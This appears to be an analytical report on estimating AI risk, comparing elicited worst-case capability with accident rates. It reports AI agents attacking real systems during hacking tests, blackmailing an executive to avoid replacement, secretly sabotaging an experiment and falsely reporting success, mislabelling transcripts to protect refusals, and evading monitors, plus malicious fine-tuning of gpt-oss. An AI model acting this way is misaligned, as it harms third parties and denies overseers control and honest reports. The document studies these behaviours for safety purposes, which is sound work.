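
Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000. That rate depends on both how often a test left a real target within reach and how often a model attacked a target it could reach, so it would be a poor forecast for a test with an open connection.

According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute gave the agents in one test internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the open internet against others, because such instructions seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against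 real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online, so the true difference between the models may be smaller or larger than these figures.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but noted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on someone being alert. An accident estimate has to count such near misses. If maintainers catch code like this nine times in ten and each miss costs $1 million, each attempt has an expected cost of $100,000, even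 if every attempt so far has failed.

### A setting that neither measure covered

The break-ins were accidental harm, because none of the testers wanted them. The models were running in the configuration for capability tests. This differed from default use because the models had been given hacking tasks and lacked their normal safeguards, and from an attacker's use because nobody had directed them at Hugging Face or the software maintainer. Nobody had established an upper bound on how often a model in that configuration would do harm that no one had asked for.

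The developers' other tests could not put an upper limit on the accident rate. These models were already known to be good at hacking, but a high capability score doesn't show how often a model will cause accidents. A clean record bounds the rate only for situations like the ones tested, and Anthropic's pre-release audits had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no solution within its scope. The Claude models had safety training, unlike helpful-only versions. However, a legitimate tester had asked them to break into something, and refusing malicious requests does little to prevent harm when the request is legitimate and the model picks the wrong target.

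OpenAI built a new test of whether models compromise systems outside their task, which made it clearer how much the configuration matters. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when the model ran with the software and system prompt of the released Codex product. With that reduction, for example, an agent that did this in 30% of research runs would do it in less than 0.3% of runs with Codex's settings. The result comes from the company that sells the product and covers only one kind of task. Still, it is a good reason not to apply the rate from the July tests to Codex customers, and not to assume that a model's good conduct in Codex will carry over to a research run.

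Test sessions need their own accident estimate because, although they are far fewer than customers' sessions, each can be much more likely to cause an accident, and the accident can do much more harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that cyber tests favour persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal the environment by default, confirm that each task has a solution, state what the model may attack, and watch the run as it happens.

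### A failure of security or of alignment

Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. On 30 July it judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. The models had received false information about their surroundings, and hacking exercises often include realistic targets. In Opus 4.7's case, the invented company shared its name with a real website. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when its target became unreachable, then tried seven more times, but a fault in the test software kept it from stopping. A properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents.

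OpenAI's account also describes operational failures. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious network activity. They traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The best evidence for a failure of alignment comes from experiments that Anthropic later ran on the transcripts. They showed that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system but rarely did so while it had a task to finish. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the tool outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

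The team also replayed the moment when the model settled on its plan to publish the malicious software. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took the harmful course in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. When the tool output included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, the model always dropped the harmful course, although in 22% of replays it then searched for a simulated way to do the same thing.

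A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the model's context, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own work came after it. These replays began in the middle of a run that was already going wrong, so the percentages don't apply to a new session. But the drop suggests that a rule at the top of the prompt may have little effect many hours later.

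Opus 4.7 already described the company as real, so further proof made no difference. In the original conditions, it went on to interact with the company's system in about 69% of replays. A notice on the system that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A clear statement of scope might well have prevented this incident. A careful human tester would have asked for permission before attacking a real company, but the model questioned whether it had the authority in only 1.5% of replays.

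AISI's incident is hard to explain as a purely operational failure. The internet access was intentional, and no containment broke. The institute admits that some of its prompts led agents to conclude, wrongly, that the task could not be solved within its limits. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

By 31 August Anthropic believed that its incidents reflected a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The other was a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September Anthropic added that its own training decisions might be part of the cause. It had trained a version of Mythos 5 with exercises that included impossible tasks, on which the model earned its reward only by accepting failure.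 It released a version trained without these exercises, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy and partly because staff found that version more usable. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that this decision was a mistake.

Anthropic's later view fits the evidence better. The chance of such an accident is the chance that a test leaves a real target exposed, multiplied by the chance that the model then attacks it. Sealing the environment lowers the first, and better training lowers the second. A company that repaired only its network would still have a model likely to exploit the next gap, but training alone would not be enough either. In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in 31% and 33%. However, the simulation was designed to provoke misconduct, and the newer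 models took such actions only when they had written, correctly, that the environment was fake, so their rates on real systems could be much lower.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where no one is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack and the product's safeguards are on. Its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The automatic checker in its coding product would have stopped two of them but blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because that run looked like a normal exercise.

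Anthropic also found this tendency outside hacking, when it simulated ordinary programming and data work that an agent could not finish without crossing the boundary of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Nobody knows how often customers' tasks are impossible in this way, but missing files and refused permissions are fairly common in office work. Anthropic's judgement is reasonable for attacks on strangers' computers but has less support for smaller oversteps, such as an agent using a colleague's password to finish a job.

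### Agents at work inside the companies

Developers' staff use new models before the public does, often on difficult engineering work and with access to important systems. METR studied this internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, and summarised the findings in its *Progress Report* (2026). METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do, sometimes egregiously, to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

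That result is worrying for an accident estimate, even without any sign that the misconduct is part of a larger plan. If misconduct is concentrated in hard tasks, its rate will rise as companies give agents harder work, unless training improves at least as fast. At these companies, harder work also often comes with wide permissions, which make each error more harmful.

METR also asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means and the motive to start a minimal one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

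METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests, two from companies that shared them anonymously, and 24 from public documents, most of which METR believes describe real use. The list excludes tests designed to provoke misconduct. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its limits and deceived someone. In five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

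The catalogue shows that such behaviour happens in real work, but not how often, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. It also can't be used to rank the companies. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, but that may only mean that Anthropic publishes more of them. METR also warns that companies may have missed or not reported worse incidents.

Monitoring limits the harm from an accident only if somebody acts on it in time. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, a week after the break-in and four days after Hugging Face had announced it. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and planning, so a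 model that has to reason in writing would find it much harder to evade them. But in Anthropic's later tests, a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions during the incident, because that reasoning described everything as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

METR argues that regularly assessing a whole company is a more promising way to judge risks of this kind than assessing one model at its public release. Company-wide assessments would cover agents that can do damage before anyone decides whether to release them.

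## What goes wrong when one measure stands in for the other

People who judge a model's risk often have a measure of its worst-case capability or its ordinary behaviour, but not both. If they use the one they have to answer both questions, their estimate of the risk can be far too low or far too high.

| What testers measured | What someone takes it to show | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
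| How often the released model helps with harmful requests | The most an attacker could get from it | Understates misuse |
| The best score a skilled team could reach | How much misuse to expect | Overstates misuse |
| How often the model misbehaves in scenarios built to provoke it | How often it will cause accidents | Overstates accidents |
| A clean record in familiar use | Safety in settings nobody has tested | Understates accidents |

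### Refusal rates as a limit on misuse

If attackers can retrain a model, its refusals are a poor guide to what they can do with it. OpenAI faced this problem before it published the parameters of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that these figures describe only the released version, which an attacker can change. The OpenAI team therefore modified gpt-oss themselves to see how dangerous it could become, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

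OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data, has the systems needed for reinforcement learning and can spend millions of dollars on computing. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could train it much further. The researchers simulated this attacker using the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

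The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did no worse on graduate-level science questions. For biology, they also trained it to search the web as it worked and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which o3 had inserted errors.

The clearest change came on a set of long written questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The score of 0 accurately described the released model's behaviour but was almost useless as an upper limit on what somebody could get from it.

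OpenAI's other biology tests use questions that are harmless in themselves, and the model rarely refused them, so refusals can't explain its weak results there. Even after the extra training, it did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Suppose a developer reports that its open-weight model complies with 0.5% of harmful requests, and a team that retrains the model gets a working result in 60% of attempts. Using 0.5% as the attacker's chance of success would understate it by a factor of 120. If only 60% of the released model's harmful answers work, an attacker who uses it without retraining succeeds in 0.3% of attempts, and retraining multiplies the success rate by 200.

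### When the two measures agree

On cybersecurity, the same study found hardly any gap between the two measures. The released model never refused OpenAI's hacking tests, so its ordinary score already came from real attempts. The team trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges of high-school, college and unclassified difficulty, and gave it a command line, hacking tools and a web browser. They blocked websites that contained the solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Its score on those rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved anything without hints.

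Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why training added so little in cybersecurity. Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and adding web search. In cybersecurity there were no refusals to remove, and search helped little because the model didn't try it in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on that sort of work. The team also tried having gpt-oss imitate a stronger model's successful runs, and using a scaffold in which it chose among several possible next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points.

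An ordinary score can be a fair estimate of elicited capability if the model already tries the task, has the tools an attacker would give it, and has had most of the relevant training. Testers have to check these conditions for each kind of harm. Somebody who had looked only at the cyber results might have concluded that malicious fine-tuning was not worth doing, and so missed the jump from 0 to above expert level in biology.

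Repeated attempts could still raise the cyber score. To estimate by how much, the team used a variant of the usual formula for at least one success in k attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α is below 1 when attempts tend to fail for the same reasons. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. The team estimated from its fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group could make that many attempts while searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, but could hardly do so on someone else's live network.

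### How the result entered the decision to publish

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged below High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. High capability in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four biology tests from SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on the cybersecurity tests.

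The team also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either area, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to publish the model. They did not judge risk from the scores alone, since OpenAI also considers threat models and available safeguards.

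METR (2025) reviewed the method at OpenAI's invitation, under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the parameters was a good idea. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. One of the most urgent was to report which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability. In response, OpenAI reported separate results for a version trained only to stop refusing.

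METR's remaining concern was the threshold for High. OpenAI argued that retrained gpt-oss is generally no better than o3, and that o3 is below High. Outsiders can check the first claim against the published scores, but not the second, because OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High. It told METR that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology, but did not share them. This weakens the argument because o3 was already above the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests that METR considered. The judgement that o3 was below High therefore seemed to depend heavily on the fourth test, which asks models to find errors in protocols.

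Wallace and colleagues may also have underestimated gpt-oss's worst-case capability. They acknowledge that their training sets were small and patchy, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. Doing so might have raised the scores, although o4-mini, whose biology data had not been filtered in the same way, did no better than gpt-oss on biology after the team trained it in the same way not to refuse requests.

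The conclusion about gpt-oss was reasonable for August 2025, when every model the team had evaluated was below High in cybersecurity. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. A developer publishing a model's parameters now would need to repeat the experiment with current models and methods.

### High scores as a forecast of attacks

After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss outscored experts on questions about planning a biological attack, but OpenAI judged that it did not give novices enough help to count as High.

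A model's test score can be a poor guide to the harm it adds. In the earlier misuse chain example, a model's full help added 4 successes among 200 attackers. Suppose the same model scores 60% on a test of the relevant skill. Anyone who read that score as the attackers' success rate would predict 120 successes, 30 times as many as the model adds. If safeguards stopped nine attackers in ten, the model would add only 0.4 successes, and the forecast would be 300 times too high.

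Comparing a retrained model with rivals that were not retrained can exaggerate the risk it adds. The OpenAI team retrained gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals, which might have improved just as much. Most other differences in the setup also favoured gpt-oss, so its lead may overstate the added risk. This bias is acceptable when a developer wants a cautious answer, and it strengthens the finding that gpt-oss was not a large advance. However, the comparison would be a poor basis for claiming that the model was uniquely dangerous.

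Discounting an elicited score because few criminals have the millions of dollars and the reinforcement-learning team needed to reach it can also understate the risk of an open-weight release, since the retraining needs to happen only once. If one group spends $2 million and publishes the result, 1,000 others can use it for little more than the cost of running it. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then releases the parameters. OpenAI had ruled such cases out of scope. Casper and colleagues add that even well-meant retraining can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe when its developer released it. An estimate for an open-weight release therefore has to account for who might retrain the model and share it, as well as who might attack.

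Overestimates also have drawbacks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3, and OpenAI suggests that open models could be especially useful where privacy or cost rules out a hosted service. A developer who withheld every model with a high elicited score would lose such benefits, sometimes without preventing any attack. Many people would accept that loss when the possible harm is on the scale of a pandemic. The case for accepting it rests on how bad the harm would be, so a test score can't settle the question.

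### Blackmail as an accident rate

The best-known example of provoked misbehaviour comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025), which tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional firm. Each model managed the firm's email and had instructions to serve American interests. The emails it read showed that a new executive was about to replace it with one that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to blackmail him, but it could threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

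In a second version, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement shared the firm's aims. A control version had neither a conflict of goals nor a threat of replacement. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model. The table gives the share of runs with blackmail for nine of the models.

| Model | Conflict and replacement | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
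| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even among deliberately provocative tests, no single figure describes how badly a model behaves. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when Anthropic removed the conflict of goals. Rates also varied with the type of misconduct. In another scenario, where a supposed rival firm asked for confidential military blueprints, Qwen3-235B leaked them in 76% of runs, although it had rarely resorted to blackmail, and Claude Opus 4 leaked them in 57%.

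The highest blackmail rates spread most widely. Anthropic's opening chart showed only five models, all with rates near 80% or above. Fortune (2025) reported DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate, although seven of the 16 models had lower rates, four of them 15% or less. The article did mention that the research used test scenarios, but a reader could easily have concluded that leading models blackmail people most of the time.

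Suppose a model misbehaves in 60% of runs of a scenario built to provoke misbehaviour, and in 2 of every million ordinary sessions. Anyone who took 60% as the ordinary rate would expect 6 million incidents in 10 million sessions, when the true number would be about 20. Both figures can be correct if the provoking conditions come up in 1 ordinary session in 300,000 and the model behaves well in the rest. If a company then gave the model work in which those conditions came up in 1 session in 3,000, the rate of misbehaviour would rise from 2 to 200 sessions per million. The scenario rate is close to the ordinary rate only when the conditions are present in nearly every session.

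### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Many critics dismissed the blackmail results because the scenarios were contrived. They certainly were. Anthropic had deliberately closed off the alternatives, implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. The company acknowledges that this forced the models to choose between failure and harm. It also mentions a "Chekhov's gun" effect: a story that introduces an affair invites the reader to expect that somebody will use it. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, described "iterating hundreds of prompts" to trigger blackmail in Claude, in a post quoted by *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*

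A more serious objection is that nobody had described a real situation in which a model would receive messages like these, so it is unclear what the percentages are supposed to predict. Some critics also argued that the models had simply recognised a piece of fiction and continued it.

Anthropic's later research partly supports that last point. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about AI characters in early training. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This explanation is only mildly reassuring, because an agent playing the part of a scheming AI can still take real actions, such as sending an email.

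The usual reply to critics is that such tests show what can happen. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that researchers should try unusual framings to find which ones lead to dangerous behaviour, and that typical behaviour is a separate matter. The essay overstates the evidence when it puts every model above 80%, but its main argument still holds because a single case proves that something is possible. Anthropic had also tuned the scenario only on its own models, so tuning doesn't easily explain why so many other developers' models behaved the same way. The essay proposes measuring how long people need to provoke the behaviour, which would give some idea of how likely it is to arise by chance.

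The critics are right about the percentages, but the reply correctly describes what the experiments establish. Anthropic itself wrote that it knew of no such case in real use and did not expect such cases to be common. Since then, an autonomous agent has tried to coerce a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library. After he rejected a change it had proposed, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The incident strengthens the argument that developers should take the behaviour seriously, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it occurs.

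The test scenarios may understate how often the model would resort to blackmail under the same conditions in real use. In a further experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. Across 500 runs, it called the situation real 21.4% of the time and a test 64.8% of the time. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called tests. The evidence is weaker than this gap suggests, because Anthropic did not assign the two beliefs at random. Whatever led the model to write that the situation was real could also have made blackmail more likely. The experiment also does not measure how often such conditions arise.

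### New scenarios in 2026

A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for other kinds of failure in newer models. The researchers ran most scenarios 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 classify the results.

In one test, the model was a research agent at an AI company and had objected to an experiment on another model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the approved data with zeros, so that the experiment finished normally but changed nothing, and then reported success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs combined, though all of them sometimes interfered openly.

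In another scenario, the founder of a failing company wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The founder wanted the deception, so this is misuse and should not count towards an accident estimate. Some models made the opposite mistake. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent warnings to investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. That counts as an action no user intended, even though the warnings were meant to protect people.

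A third scenario involved confidential safety results that a model believed its company was misreporting. The model itself sent confidential information outside the company in only 9 of 260 runs, three of them with Claude Opus 4.7. The team could not reliably count the runs in which a model coached an employee to disclose the problem.

These rates predict accidents no better than the earlier ones. Lynch and colleagues warn that they were searching for failures and often adjusted details to suit the models they were working with. A low rate may mean only that they hadn't found the version of the scenario that would make that model fail. Even at face value, no failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 15% in that scenario.

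One of their experiments avoids much of this difficulty by changing only what the judges are told about how their labels will be used. The team showed AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. When Claude Opus 4.8 read that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train such refusals away, it gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When it read that "compliant" labels would be used that way instead, the figure fell to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated use of the labels must have made the difference.

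The experiment identifies a condition that developers can look for and remove, and provoked tests can be good at finding such conditions. For Claude Mythos Preview, a stricter definition of compliance cut the error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. The experiment still doesn't show how often AI judges mislabel transcripts in practice. Its findings also matter for measuring ordinary behaviour, because developers rely on AI judges to count misconduct.

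### Clean records in unfamiliar settings

Suppose a model completes a million chat sessions without causing harm. The 3/n rule bounds its rate of harm in chat at about 3 per million sessions. The developer then lets it act as an agent, and it causes harm in 1 in 1,000 agent sessions. If these make up a tenth of all sessions, the overall rate is at least 100 per million, more than 30 times the bound. The chat record was accurate, but it included no agent sessions.

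Something similar happened with Claude 4, the family that included Opus 4. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but not for settings such as the blackmail scenario, in which the model could send emails by itself. The team considered whether other parts of training had rewarded the misconduct, and concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible.

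A developer can fix a model's failures on a test in a way that makes its new score misleading. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted blackmail in Anthropic's test, compared with up to 96% of the time for Opus 4. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test. A perfect score is much weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if the model was trained on similar scenarios.

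Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The rate may have been low partly because the model recognised the test. Lynch and colleagues note that it rose from 0% to about 7% when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness.

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations like the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. The team got the same improvement from a far smaller set of conversations in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma. Those conversations looked nothing like the test, and the model trained on them also did better on a separate, broader audit.

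One practical check on a clean record is how closely the test resembles the model's training. Good behaviour in situations unlike any the model trained on is better evidence of how it will behave in the next unfamiliar one. Training directly on the test can do harm because it removes the warning sign but leaves much of the underlying problem.

A model that behaves well in a new and difficult test may still behave badly in a similar one. After the break-ins of 2026, which Anthropic had not foreseen in its pre-release audits, the company built a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face. Claude Mythos 5 never carried out the attack in this test, but it took severely harmful actions in most runs of the company's other simulated hacking exercise.

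## How company frameworks and the EU code combine the two measures

A developer that has measured both a model's worst-case capability and its ordinary behaviour still needs a rule for turning the results into a decision. The simplest rule is a capability threshold, which requires the developer to add stronger safeguards before release once elicited capability reaches a stated level. A developer can also set separate limits for misuse risk and accident risk, and release a model only if it meets both. It could instead combine the measures into a single score, so that a good result on one makes up for a bad result on the other. Or it could write a structured argument that makes separate claims about capability, propensity and safeguards, each with its own evidence.

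### Testing the rules on two agents

In a hypothetical comparison, coding agent A writes a working exploit in 80% of attempts and destroys a user's files in one session per million. Coding agent B writes a working exploit in 5% of attempts and destroys a user's files in one session per thousand.

Under a threshold of 50% on exploits, agent A's developer must add safeguards against attackers. Because the threshold is based on hacking skill, it has no effect on agent B, whose accidents require hardly any skill but will ruin somebody's work about 1,000 times in a million sessions.

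A developer can handle both agents by setting separate limits for misuse and accidents. Suppose it accepts at most one extra successful attack a year and at most ten destructive accidents per million sessions. Agent B exceeds the accident limit, so it fails whatever its hacking score. Agent A meets the accident limit, and its developer can release it if safeguards reduce the expected number of extra attacks to one a year or fewer. The misuse limit has to apply to the risk that remains after safeguards, because a limit on the raw exploit score would rule out every skilled agent, including one that only vetted security researchers could use.

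Suppose the developer rates each kind of danger from 0 to 10, averages the two ratings and releases any agent that scores below 6. Agent A gets 9 for misuse and 1 for accidents, and agent B gets 1 for misuse and 9 for accidents, so both average 5 and pass. But a low rating for one danger doesn't offset a high rating for the other, because the two ratings concern different harms with different causes. An attacker who gets past agent A's safeguards receives the same help with an exploit however careful the agent is with its users' files.

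Adding up expected harms in a common unit is easier to defend, since losses from theft and losses from software errors can both be measured in dollars. But a limit on the total alone is hard to apply because, although developers can count accidents, their estimates of misuse can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If a developer expects $1 million of each, the true total could be anywhere from $1.1 million to $11 million, and better data on accidents would hardly narrow that range. The victims also differ, so preventing accidental file losses for other people does not compensate a hospital that loses its records to an attacker.

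The structured argument is called a safety case, which *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. Aviation and nuclear power already use such reports. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also limit the argument to a particular context, so a safety case for a hosted agent does not cover publishing the agent's parameters.

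A safety case can handle both invented agents properly because it makes a separate argument for each threat. However, a long argument can fail at any step. If it needs three independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only about 86%.

### When good behaviour can count against capability

A low propensity can properly offset a high capability when the harm happens only if the model itself sets out to do something. The rate of harm is then a product:

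harm per session = attempts per session × success per attempt × share that safeguards miss

Suppose an older agent tries to leave its sealed environment in 1 session per 10,000 and succeeds in 10% of attempts, while a newer one tries in 1 session per million and succeeds in 90%. With the same safeguards, the newer agent escapes about a tenth as often, because it tries a hundredth as often but is nine times as likely to succeed when it does.

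In misuse, the attacker supplies the attempt, so the model's restraint helps only as a safeguard.

Even for a model's own misconduct, the offset is sound only if testers can trust the measured rate of attempts. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in real use. Testers also have to measure the rate in situations like those in which the model will work. The developer has to keep control of the parameters, because retraining can quickly change the model's tendencies.

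Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows that better behaviour may not offset greater skill. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that, according to the system card, the model took overeager or mistaken actions less often than any earlier model. Anthropic still rated its overall risk higher than for previous models, though very low. This is possible because rarer mistakes can do more damage in total if each one is worse.

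### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Most company frameworks start from capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine features the frameworks tend to share. One is an intention to test models in ways that do not underestimate their full capabilities. The list has no equivalent for measuring how a model tends to behave.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical capability thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could make existing ways to cause severe harm easier, and a Critical model could create new ones. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether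 or not it plans to release the model.

In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the first model the company has placed at this level.

Once a model passes a threshold, OpenAI has to argue that its safeguards are good enough, and its framework separates the risk of malicious users from the risk of a misaligned model. For malicious users, the company can argue that they cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would stop them before they did too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misalignment, it can argue that the model cannot carry out the harm by itself, that the model reliably acts on human values or follows instructions, or that oversight and limits on the surrounding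 system would prevent the harm.

Propensity matters in the framework's arguments about misaligned models. Evidence that a model faithfully follows instructions supports the claim that it won't cause severe harm on its own initiative, but doesn't support the claims about malicious users. Since the company also has to deal with malicious users, good conduct by the model can't justify weak safeguards against them.

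According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on capabilities and another on safeguards. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who can reject it. A committee of the board oversees their decisions.

The framework therefore combines different kinds of rules. A capability threshold determines whether OpenAI needs a safety argument, which must then address the two threats separately. The framework requires no such argument for a model below High, however careless the model is. OpenAI has measured how often its coding agents overwrite users' edits, but none of the thresholds depends on that rate.

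The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, also starts from capability. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company does nothing to reduce that risk. The levels for misuse cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. Other levels cover models that could speed up or automate AI research.

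The framework assesses even misalignment through capability. Its levels for "instrumental reasoning" concern whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control, not how often it tries. A developer that can show a model is unable to evade even basic oversight doesn't need to prove that the model is well behaved. This is a strong argument, but it no longer holds once a model can evade that oversight.

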